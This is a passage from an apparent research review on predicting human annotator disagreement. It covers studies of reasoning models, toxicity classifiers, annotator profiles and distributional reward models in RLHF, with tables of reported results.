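Opt-ICL takes its probabilities from the model without letting it reason first. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether reasoning improves such predictions. They compared chat models that answered immediately, the same models told to think step by step, and reasoning models from DeepSeek. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

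The prompts contained the guidelines that the human annotators had probably received and told the model to consider why people might disagree. Some also included five examples. The researchers either asked the model what share of annotators would answer "yes" or asked it for the most likely answer ten times and counted the "yes" answers. With the second method, a model that expects 40 percent of people to object may still give the majority's answer all ten times. The stated shares followed the variance of human answers better than the counts did in 95 percent of comparisons.

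The table shows the linear correlation between predicted and actual variance on 1,000 random items per dataset. The language model figures are averages over the five sizes, using stated shares and no examples. DeBERTa is a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of items, each with several human labels.

| Model | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion | Preferred chatbot reply |
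|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, no reasoning | 0.362 | 0.183 | 0.337 | 0.096 | 0.143 |
| Chat models, step by step | 0.363 | 0.192 | 0.329 | 0.116 | 0.177 |
| Reasoning models | 0.374 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.121 | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.554 | 0.336 | 0.530 | 0.289 | 0.020 |

Reasoning changed these correlations very little. Records of human disagreement mattered far more, except for chatbot replies, where the fine-tuned model learned nothing useful. On the other four datasets, DeBERTa also beat the best language model of any size.

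Reasoning mattered more on a second set of items, where the minority was between a third and half of the annotators. The reasoning models came closer to the actual share than the chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. Without examples, the average error across the datasets was 0.26 for chat models that answered immediately, 0.21 for chat models that thought step by step, and 0.25 for reasoning models. With examples, the reasoning models had the largest error of the three. Thinking step by step helped the chat models, so reasoning itself does not explain the reasoning models' poor results.

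None of these averages is good. Someone who always guessed an even split on these items would never be off by more than 0.17. A model can't use that shortcut, because it isn't told which items are divisive, but the comparison shows how often the models missed divided responses. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model differed and found that the reasoning models usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models took more account of differences in people's backgrounds.

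Evidence on newer models is mostly indirect. Xu and Jurgens cite 2026 research in which long reasoning mainly determined the final answer instead of improving the predicted distribution. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an attempt to make language models imitate individual experts by giving them the experts' writing, including PhD dissertations. The imitations all gave nearly the same answers, while models from different companies varied much more.

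The researchers then had GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 825 utterances that experts had already labeled. The more the three models disagreed, the less accurate their majority answer was. A system could therefore use disagreement among models to identify difficult items without any record of human disagreement. But the researchers measured accuracy against the experts' labels, so the result shows where models make mistakes rather than where experts disagree with each other.

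Simple features of a text are not a reliable substitute either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined six such features, including length, rare words and hedging, and found inconclusive evidence that they predict disagreement.

### What was new in the competition

The test items were new, but they came from the same four datasets as the training items, with the same questions and answer scales. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people, which a real application would probably need. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Nobody had published the paraphrase data before, so language models were unlikely to have memorized it, but the teams received 400 of its items for training. The competition did not compare any system with a novelty score.

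One of Sorensen and Choi's experiments comes closer to testing the model on a new dataset. They skipped the training on the competition's data, so the model had learned only from other datasets, none of them about irony. The distance for irony distributions was 0.486, a third of the way from the baseline's score to the full system's. The error rate for individuals was 31.6 percent, the same as the baseline's. The prompt still contained each annotator's earlier answers about irony, so the model was predicting the answers of people who had already answered questions about irony.

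### What a model of individuals could add

Suppose the office system predicts how likely each of the ten tenants is to accept a camera in the kitchen. It might give all ten a probability of 0.5, or it might give five of them 0.9 and the other five 0.1. The average is 0.5 either way, so a model that predicts only the label distribution can't tell these cases apart. A model of individuals can, because the variance of a yes-or-no answer has two parts:

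p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i

Here p_i is tenant i's probability of accepting and p̄ is the average. The total is 0.25 in both cases. In the first, all of it comes from uncertainty about each tenant's answer. In the second, only 0.09 does, and the other 0.16 comes from predictable differences between tenants. The system could use those differences to identify whom to consult first and to update its prediction without new labels when a tenant moves out.

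These benefits depend on whether tenants' earlier answers help predict their views on the new option. Suppose two tenants gave the same answers to every question about heating, cleaning and dogs, but one objects to cameras because a previous employer secretly filmed her. If their demographics are also the same, the model has to make the same prediction for both, so it can't predict that they will disagree. If no tenant's record contains information about cameras, the model can only give everyone the same probability, based on what it has learned about other people and cameras, and modeling individuals adds nothing to its prediction for the group.

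Earlier answers could easily help predict later ones in the competition because both addressed the same question on the same scale. The earlier answers partly taught a model how each person used that scale. One paraphrase annotator, for example, often chose 0. Knowing that habit helps predict the annotator's next paraphrase rating, but it doesn't show how they would answer a different kind of question, such as whether they would mind being filmed at lunch.

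## Toxic comments and sentiment: moving a disagreement signal to new data

People often disagree about whether a remark is offensive, so collections of offensive text are a natural place to test whether a model can predict disagreement. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, could find no existing disagreement predictor to compare theirs with. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of five collections, in which three or five people had judged:

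- whether a social media post is offensive;
- how many people would agree with a rule of thumb, such as that it is okay to have an abortion;
- which of two actions is less ethical;
- the sentiment of a Yelp review;
- the politeness of a request on a Wikipedia discussion page.

The model predicted the share of annotators who did not choose the majority answer. If one of three annotators calls a post offensive and the other two call it inoffensive, the share is 1/3. The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the disagreement and rarely predicts disagreement where there is none. Given only the text, the model scored 66.0 out of 100 on the posts, 56.8 on the requests, 52.3 on the rules of thumb, 34.2 on the pairs of actions and 11.8 on the reviews.

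Two of the collections recorded the annotators' demographics, and adding them had very different effects depending on how the researchers did it.

| Input | Posts: F1 | Posts: squared error | Rules of thumb: F1 | Rules of thumb: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.0 | 0.086 | 52.3 | 0.056 |
| Text and all annotators' demographics | 65.4 | 0.086 | 14.6 | 0.065 |
| Text and one annotator's demographics | 85.6 | 0.033 | 48.8 | 0.009 |

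Wan and colleagues conclude that demographics help, but the improvement more likely comes from repeated texts. The version with one annotator's details repeats each text three or five times, always with the same correct answer. If copies of a text ended up in both the training and the test data, the model could have memorized the answer. Demographics are a less likely explanation because the details of the whole group, which include that annotator's, did not help at all. The main article doesn't explain how the researchers divided the copies, though they mention the repetition as a possible reason for the improvement.

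*SafeWebUH at SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition entry, also reports that information about annotators improved predictions about abuse in conversations with chatbots. But its model gave one tweet a 0.85 probability of being offensive because a hashtag contained a swear word, although three of five annotators considered the tweet inoffensive. The model therefore predicted near agreement where annotators were almost evenly split. A model that relies on swear words may do even worse on a platform where people use them differently.

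### Old classifiers and new topics

These experiments tested each model on the collection it had trained on. Zhang and Çöltekin did the same, while Bisharat and colleagues repeated their cyberbullying comparison on two other collections. For offensive language, no published study seems to have tested a trained disagreement predictor on a different collection. Sorensen and Choi ran a similar experiment on irony, but their prompts included the annotators' earlier answers about irony.

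Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, tested whether disagreement among classifiers predicts disagreement among people. They trained five slightly different classifiers on an older collection of abusive tweets, then applied the classifiers to tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five people judged each of 10,753 of these tweets, a sample with similar numbers of five-to-zero, four-to-one and three-to-two votes among the classifiers.

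They report a correlation of 0.51 between the classifiers' votes and people's votes. But the votes are placed on a scale from unanimously inoffensive to unanimously offensive, so classifiers can do well just by recognizing offensive tweets. If we compare only how much the classifiers agreed with each other and how much people agreed with each other, the published counts give a correlation of about 0.16.

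| Classifiers' votes | Tweets that split people three to two |
|---|---|
| All "not offensive" | 8% |
| Four to one, either way | 32% |
| Three to two, either way | 34% |
| All "offensive" | 33% |

People usually agreed with each other about tweets that all five classifiers labeled inoffensive. But they were as divided over tweets that all five labeled offensive as they were over tweets that the classifiers labeled differently. A system that used agreement among its models to predict agreement among people would have missed these disputes.

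### Asking about six kinds of toxicity

Ni and colleagues point out that developers often have no repeated labels for a new task. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a signal that doesn't need them. It comes from a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, which Yadav calls System One without identifying the product.

The main test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. Yadav deliberately included many comments on which raters had split, and counted the quarter with the highest entropy as contested. The model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. One was whether the comment was toxic. Six covered kinds of toxicity that the collection also records: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexually explicit content.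 The other three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

If p is the model's probability that a comment is toxic, and p_1 to p_6 are its answers about the six kinds, the two signals are:

own uncertainty = 1 − |2p − 1|

spread = (1/6) Σ_j H(p_j)

H(p_j) is the entropy of answer j in bits. The name "spread" is slightly misleading, because the score measures how uncertain the individual answers are, not how far apart they are. Three certain yeses and three certain noes give a score of 0, while six answers of 0.5 give a score of 1.

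Suppose the model gives a comment a 0.96 probability of being toxic, so its uncertainty about toxicity is only 0.08. It gives 0.6 for an insult, 0.5 for an identity attack, 0.3 for severe toxicity, 0.1 for obscenity, 0.02 for a threat and 0.01 for sexual content. The entropies of these six probabilities are 0.97, 1, 0.88, 0.47, 0.14 and 0.08. They average 0.59 because the model's predictions are uncertain about how the comment is toxic, even though there is little uncertainty that it is.

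The spread identified contested comments with an AUROC of 0.75, and its rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.60. The model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and a rank correlation of −0.04. Low confidence is also a common novelty score, and here it failed to detect disagreement.

The model's own uncertainty failed to predict disagreement partly because the model called comments toxic too readily. In a random sample of ordinary comments, only 49 percent of raters, on average, called a comment toxic when the model gave it a 0.97 probability of being toxic. One comment in the main test read "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain." The model gave it a probability of 0.96, but only 59 percent of raters called it toxic. As with the five tweet classifiers, people were often divided over comments that the model confidently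 called toxic.

Recalibration might therefore have improved the model's own uncertainty. Yadav fitted a correction that lowered a probability of 0.5 to 0.24, closer to the share of raters who would call such a comment toxic. Uncertainty computed from corrected probabilities would be highest where the model predicts an even split among raters, so it is an obvious alternative to the spread. Yadav reports how well this uncertainty reduced the cost of moderation, but not how well it identified contested comments.

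The choice of sub-questions mattered a great deal. The same entropy score had an AUROC of 0.52 when Yadav computed it from the questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets. All 20 possible sets of three from the six toxicity questions did better, with an average of 0.72, so the number of questions doesn't explain the difference.

### Disagreement and the cost of mistakes

The spread was much less useful for reducing the cost of moderation. Yadav set the cost of leaving a toxic comment up at 5, removing a harmless one at 1 and asking a human at 0.5, and treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was toxic. If raters split evenly, leaving the comment up costs 2.5 on average and removing it costs 0.5, so asking a human saves nothing. If one in six raters calls a comment toxic, either automatic decision costs 0.83 on average, so asking a human saves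 0.33.

With these costs, choosing comments by the spread worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing by the model's own uncertainty worked better, but partly by luck. That uncertainty was highest at a raw probability of 0.5, which happened to correspond to about 24 percent of raters, close to the point where asking saves the most.

In this calculation, removing a comment that half the raters accept counts as a minor mistake. A system that defers because people disagree would not treat it as minor.

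### From toxicity to hate speech

Yadav then tested the model on 7,599 comments from a different platform, where annotators had judged hate speech instead of toxicity. The model still classified comments well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but the spread's AUROC for identifying contested comments fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Developers who monitored only accuracy would have missed this drop.

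Yadav repeated the test with a continuous measure of annotator disagreement, and the rank correlation was only 0.15, so coarse labels were not the cause. The disagreement was also at least partly predictable, since the models that Zhang and Çöltekin trained on a different selection from the same hate speech collection reached rank correlations above 0.4.

Yadav's explanation is construct shift. The six sub-questions matched the kinds of toxicity recorded in Civil Comments, but not the reasons people disagreed in the new data. For example, a model may be unsure whether a remark about someone's driving is an insult. That doubt is relevant to whether people will call the remark toxic, but they may all agree that it isn't hate speech because it doesn't attack a group. Similarly, a system that asked whether the tenants would find a kitchen camera ugly, noisy or expensive could miss a dispute about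 privacy.

The questions on sarcasm, coded language and targets support this explanation. Their AUROC was 0.52 on Civil Comments, so poorly matched questions can ruin the signal even when the platform stays the same. But this doesn't prove that poor matching caused the failure on hate speech, because the question, platform, annotators and mix of comments all changed at once.

Comparing several models on 435 Civil Comments helps separate these causes. The table shows how well each model's uncertainty and spread identified contested comments.

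| Model | Trained on Civil Comments | Own uncertainty | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | yes | 0.773 | 0.741 |
| Google's Perspective | yes | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| HateBERT, fine-tuned | yes | 0.700 | not available |
| Detoxify, original version | no, on Wikipedia comments | 0.645 | 0.605 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | not specifically | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| System One | unknown | 0.562 | 0.607 |

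The original version of Detoxify was trained on Wikipedia comments, so Civil Comments was a new platform for it, but the question was much the same. Both of its signals were weaker than those of the version trained on Civil Comments, but still better than chance. This suggests that a change of platform alone does not necessarily eliminate a disagreement signal, which makes construct shift a more plausible cause of the failure. But the evidence is limited. If a quarter of the 435 comments counted as contested, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, and Wikipedia and Civil Comments could differ less from each other than Civil Comments does from the hate speech collection.

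The mix of comments may also have contributed. The spread's AUROC was 0.29 higher than that of System One's own uncertainty on the full set, but less than 0.05 higher on the 435 comments, which came from the same collection. A different selection of comments can therefore remove most of the advantage even when the question and platform stay the same.

A better test would keep the 7,599 comments and replace the sub-questions with ones suited to hate speech. If the spread then predicted which comments were contested, neither the platform nor the mix of comments could explain the original failure. Yadav proposes trying matched sub-questions on other collections, including the tweets from Leonardelli and colleagues. Until someone does, construct shift is a plausible but unproven explanation of the failure.

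### What training on the same comments adds

Even without sub-questions, the uncertainty of the classifiers trained on Civil Comments tracked human disagreement better than either of System One's signals did on the same 435 comments. Some of these classifiers may have been trained on the test comments, which would inflate their results. But a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words had an AUROC of 0.695 on the full set, and Yadav scored it only on comments left out of its training.

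That classifier had learned only from majority labels, but like the image classifiers trained on one label per picture, it could still learn which comments are contested. Local labels can therefore provide a disagreement signal even if nobody kept the individual votes. Yadav did not report how well any of these classifiers' uncertainty predicted disagreement on the hate speech comments, so it is unknown whether their advantage would hold there.

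The audit also compared the accuracy and calibration of System One with those of 14 frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but on only 56 comments. It did not test whether the newer models' uncertainty tracks disagreement.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, and other researchers can't repeat it on the same product without knowing what it is. Yadav plans to release the recorded answers, which would at least let them check the analysis. Civil Comments is public, so System One may have been trained on it, although the model classified the hate speech comments at least as well. More importantly, the spread was never trained on records of disagreement, so it was not a disagreement predictor in the usual sense. Its failure shows that a signal can stop working when the question changes, but not that a trained predictor would fail the same way.

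### From tweets to blog posts

A model can also fail on new data because the data comes from different people. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) study cases where the best answer to the same input depends on the person or source it comes from. In their main example, five annotators rated the sentiment of "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Two chose "very positive", two "somewhat positive" and one "very negative".

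They prove that information about the annotator can raise the best achievable accuracy by at least γε/2. Here γ is the smallest lead that the most likely answer has over the next one when the annotator's profile is known, and ε is the chance that two random profiles have different most likely answers. Suppose there are two equally common profiles, and annotators with the first have a 90 percent chance of calling a sentence positive, while those with the second have a 10 percent chance. The lead is 0.8 for both profiles, and two random profiles differ half of the time, so the guaranteed gain is 0.8 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.2. Accuracy actually rises by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9.

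To test the idea, the researchers trained the language model BERT on 59,235 sentences from tweets and tested it on 1,419 from blog posts about age. Four or five people had rated each sentence on a five-point scale. Given only the sentence, BERT predicted 49.1 percent of the individual ratings correctly. Accuracy rose to 90.5 percent when the researchers added a profile of the annotator, with details such as age, income, education and politics. An earlier method based on annotator embeddings reached 64.6 percent.

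This gain is surprisingly large. The teams in the 2025 competition found much smaller benefits from demographics. And if the people who rated the blog posts contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time, as annotators did in research that Xu and Jurgens cite, the model would have predicted their ratings better than their own earlier ratings could.

One possible explanation is that the model recognized individual annotators. The profile has twelve details, which together could identify many of them. The tweets had 1,481 annotators and the blog posts had 878, but Zhu and colleagues don't say whether anyone rated both. If many did, the model may have recognized them by their profiles, and the test would involve new text but few new people.

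Their experiment on Amazon reviews did use new people. The model predicted a review's star rating, and giving it 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, raised accuracy only from 72.2 to 73.4 percent. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because this one came from writing samples and the other from demographic profiles. But the smaller gain may be a more realistic guide to how much a system can improve with information about people who weren't in its training data.

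Neither experiment measured contestedness. Each Amazon review had one rating, from its author, so there was no disagreement to predict. The blog sentences had several ratings each, but the researchers reported only the accuracy of individual predictions, which can be a poor measure of how well a model predicts disagreement. In the example with two profiles, a model that sees only the sentence can be at most 50 percent accurate. But if it gives "positive" a probability of 0.5, it has predicted the label distribution perfectly, and a system could use that prediction to decide when to ask.

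If its accuracy is genuine, the model with profiles probably captured much of the disagreement, since no single answer could be right for all the annotators of a contested sentence. But a system would need to know whose opinions to predict and have their profiles. The text-only model's low accuracy doesn't show that it failed to recognize contested sentences. Researchers could check both models without new labels by averaging the predicted probabilities for each blog sentence and comparing their spread with that of the recorded ratings.

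## Chatbot replies: reward models that predict a spread of preferences

Chatbot developers collect human judgments on a large scale, usually by showing people two replies to the same request and asking which they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score, and then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As the chatbot changes, it writes replies unlike any that people have rated, so the reward model constantly has to score new kinds of replies.

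Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A scores one point higher, and 88 percent if A scores two points higher.

### How one score hides a split

Suppose raters compare four replies to the same request. One is good, one is middling and one is bad, and all the raters rank them in that order. The fourth is a joke, which half the raters like best and half like least.

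| Reply | Beats the good reply | Beats the bad reply | Beats the other reply in this table | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Joke | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If every pair comes up equally often, the good reply scores 1.29 and the bad one −1.29. The model then predicts that the good reply beats the middling reply and the joke 78 percent of the time each, when the true figures are 100 percent for the middling reply and 50 percent for the joke. The scores don't show which of those two replies divides people.

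*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. Given enough comparisons between random pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their average win rate, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. The middling reply and the joke both win half the time, so they get the same score.

They attribute the problem to hidden context, which is any information that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. It includes who the rater is, what instructions the rater received and any momentary whim. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit by one point for 80 percent of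 users and raises it by ten points for the other 20 percent. The average benefit of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80 percent of the comparisons favor the reply without it, so a chatbot trained with the reward model learns to leave it out. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

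Distributional preference learning predicts a distribution of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. The mean-and-variance model gives each reply a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose the good reply has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. It beats a middling reply with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation 99 percent of the time, but a joke with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 only 58 percent of the time. A model can therefore learn that the joke is divisive even if each rater makes only one choice, because the joke beats good replies more often, and bad replies less often, than the middling reply does.

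The categorical model instead gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. It can represent two opposing camps by placing half of the probability at each end, while a normal distribution always has its peak in the middle. Both models are designed to describe variation due to hidden context, not uncertainty due to an unfamiliar reply.

To estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from hidden context, the researchers use

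r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a reply's distribution)

If the replies' mean scores have a variance of 0.03 and the average variance within a reply's distribution is 0.01, r² is 0.75. Differences between replies account for three quarters of the variation, and hidden context accounts for the rest.

A developer can also choose replies more cautiously by ranking them by a low quantile of the distribution instead of the mean. The 0.01-quantile is the score that a reply falls below only 1 percent of the time, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. If the joke had a mean of 0.5, it would rank above the middling reply by mean but below it by 0.01-quantile, with 0.5 − 11.6 = −11.1 compared with −0.7.

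This rule lets a system avoid contested options without asking anyone. If half of the tenants hate the idea of a kitchen camera and nobody much minds going without one, the system would leave the kitchen as it is. But if both 19 °C and 22 °C divide the tenants, the rule still picks one. A system that used the spread to decide when to ask would detect that every option is contested.

### Unsafe requests

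Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons between replies. Raters chose the more helpful reply in half of the pairs and the less harmful reply in the other half. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't include which instruction the raters followed, so the instruction is hidden context.

At first, a model could infer the hidden instruction from the request, because most requests in the harmlessness half were attempts to get a harmful reply. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 used the same instruction as the original raters, it agreed with them 63 percent of the time.

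The test used 187 requests written to get around a chatbot's safety training, chosen because only one of ChatGPT and Claude replied safely. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the unsafe reply, and how often it chose the more helpful reply to ordinary requests.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the unsafe reply | Chose the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
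| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01-quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking by the low quantile reduced the categorical model's failures from 60 pairs to 25, with no loss of helpfulness. The standard model failed on 47. The mean-and-variance model improved less, and the difference between its 38 failures and the standard model's 47 could be due to chance.

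The models' lower r² on the combined labels also indicated that those labels followed conflicting instructions. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The measure is useful only for comparisons within one type of model, because the first model scored 0.53 on the conflicting labels and the second scored 0.53 on harmlessness labels alone.

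The test requests and replies came from a different source than the training data, but the training data contained the same conflict. It included many attempts to get harmful replies, with some labels favoring refusal and others favoring help. The researchers did not collect human ratings of the 187 pairs, so the result doesn't show whether the predicted spread matches how much people would disagree about them. They also didn't try a novelty score. Refusals tend to be short and similar to one another, so a score that penalized unusual replies might have favored the safe ones too.

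### Ten sources of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement among real raters in two collections of comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with each reply scored from 1 to 5 by three to five people. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the items with the most disagreement, which the researchers had to recover.

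The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different replies, unless every rater called the replies tied or only slightly different. By this measure, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were diverging. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one rater who strongly preferred it. The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the disagreements by source into ten categories. A pair could belong to more than one category.

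| Source | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | which interpretation to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | creative style | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | caution about possible harm | 16% | 0% |
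| Capabilities | what the chatbot should claim it can't do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | how to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | mistakes that some raters missed or minded less | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the reasons from the replies instead of asking the raters. Two replies usually differ in length whether or not people disagree about them, and the researchers did not check how often the same differences appear in pairs that all the raters agreed about.

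These collections are also of limited use for training a system that should defer when values conflict, because most of the disagreements in them concern length, layout or style. Only the disagreements about safety and refusals resemble a dispute over a kitchen camera, and HelpSteer2 has very few of those.

### Finding the divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to match the full distribution of raters' answers. In their mean-and-variance model, the difference between the two replies' rewards has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The ρ term accounts for people judging similar replies similarly, and the researchers set ρ based on the share of raters who called the pair a tie. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a strong preference. Training minimizes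 the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the raters' answers.

Answers about ties and strength of preference are very informative about the spread of preferences. If two replies have the same mean reward and the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68 percent ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20 percent ties and 23 percent strong preferences for each reply. Data that recorded only which reply won would show an even split in both cases.

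Their classification model predicts the share of raters who will give a reply each score from 1 to 5, much like the soft-label classifiers for retinal photographs. It measures how divisive a reply is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. For example, the result is 0.12 if the model predicts that 30 percent of raters will give a 1 and 40 percent a 5, and 0 if it predicts that everyone will give a 3.

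The models then had to identify the pairs with strongly diverging preferences. For a standard reward model, a small gap between the two scores counted as a sign of disagreement. The researchers call their measure "Diverging ID AUROC", where ID means identification. In research on novelty scores, ID usually means in-distribution, but this measure doesn't compare familiar replies with unfamiliar ones.

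| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (one score) | 0.400 | not tested |
| Skywork (one score) | 0.494 | not tested |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained as by Siththaranjan and colleagues | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on answer distributions | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classification, trained on answer distributions | not applicable | 0.648 |

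All the single-score models, including two large public ones, were slightly worse than chance at predicting disagreement. One likely reason is that a small gap between two replies' scores can also mean that everyone finds them equally good. The best distributional models scored about 0.16 higher in AUROC than the Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels. The new mean-and-variance model was also just as accurate at predicting which reply people preferred.

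These are still weak detectors. Each collection had 500 test pairs. If they contained the usual share of strongly diverging pairs, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so some of the differences between the distributional models may be due to chance.

If a large gap between Nemotron's scores were treated as the sign of disagreement, its AUROC would be 0.600, close to the best result on MultiPref. Perhaps people disagree more about very different replies, which also tend to get very different scores. A developer would need some records of disagreement to know whether a large or a small gap signals it, but might not need to train a new model.

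The test pairs came from the same two collections as the training pairs, so they had only the mildest of the four degrees of newness. The researchers did not test a novelty score, although they could have done so on the same 500 pairs.

They also applied their classification model to WildBench, a set of real user requests, with replies from five leading chatbots of the time. They averaged the predicted divisiveness of the five replies to each request and read the 50 requests with the highest averages. For 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and 8 requests were underspecified. Disputes over whether to comply made up only 4 percent of the disagreements in HelpSteer2, so the model appears to generalize to new requests and new chatbots.

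However, nobody rated these replies for the study, and the researchers didn't report how common such cases were among the other requests. One of the three top-ranked requests asked for the solution to an integral shown in an online picture. One chatbot answered as if it had seen the picture, and another said it couldn't view images. The request may have ranked highly because the model's estimate of the replies' quality was uncertain, rather than because people would disagree about them. A novelty score might also have flagged this request.

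### What the spread consists of

Even an accurate prediction of the spread doesn't show what causes it. Votes on replies A and B can split evenly because half of the raters always prefer A and half always prefer B, because every rater decides on a whim, or because nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous votes on a single pair of replies can distinguish these cases.

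Two changes to the survey would solve the problem. An option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference. Asking the same people twice separates lasting differences from whims, because

D_different − D_same = τ / 2

τ measures lasting disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares D_different, how often two people disagree, with D_same, how often one person changes their answer when asked again. If two people disagree 50 percent of the time and one person changes their answer 20 percent of the time, τ is 0.6. If people change their answers as often as they disagree with others, τ is 0. So far, the researchers have tested τ only on artificial data.

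Distributional reward models use more information than the votes on a single pair provide, since they can compare a reply's results against many other replies. But they would also predict a large spread for a reply that confuses every rater into choosing at random.

Such inconsistency seems to be common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts who judged each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. These figures come from different tasks and answer scales, so they can't be put directly into the formula, but they make it likely that a considerable part of the disagreement in such collections would not persist if the same people answered again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues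 that some answers don't reflect any underlying preference.

### Newer models and unfamiliar requests

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a mean-and-variance model can multiply all of its means and standard deviations by the same number without changing any predicted preference. To give the spread a fixed scale, they add two fixed thresholds and use labels for whether each reply exceeds them. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 percent of judgments put a reply above −1 and 16 percent put it above 1, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 60 and 40 percent, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is about 4.

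In the experiments, though, the threshold labels came from other AI models, with one score per reply. These labels contain no information about how people differ, so the model could learn about those differences only from the ordinary preference data. The labels may also have helped simply by passing on a stronger model's judgment.

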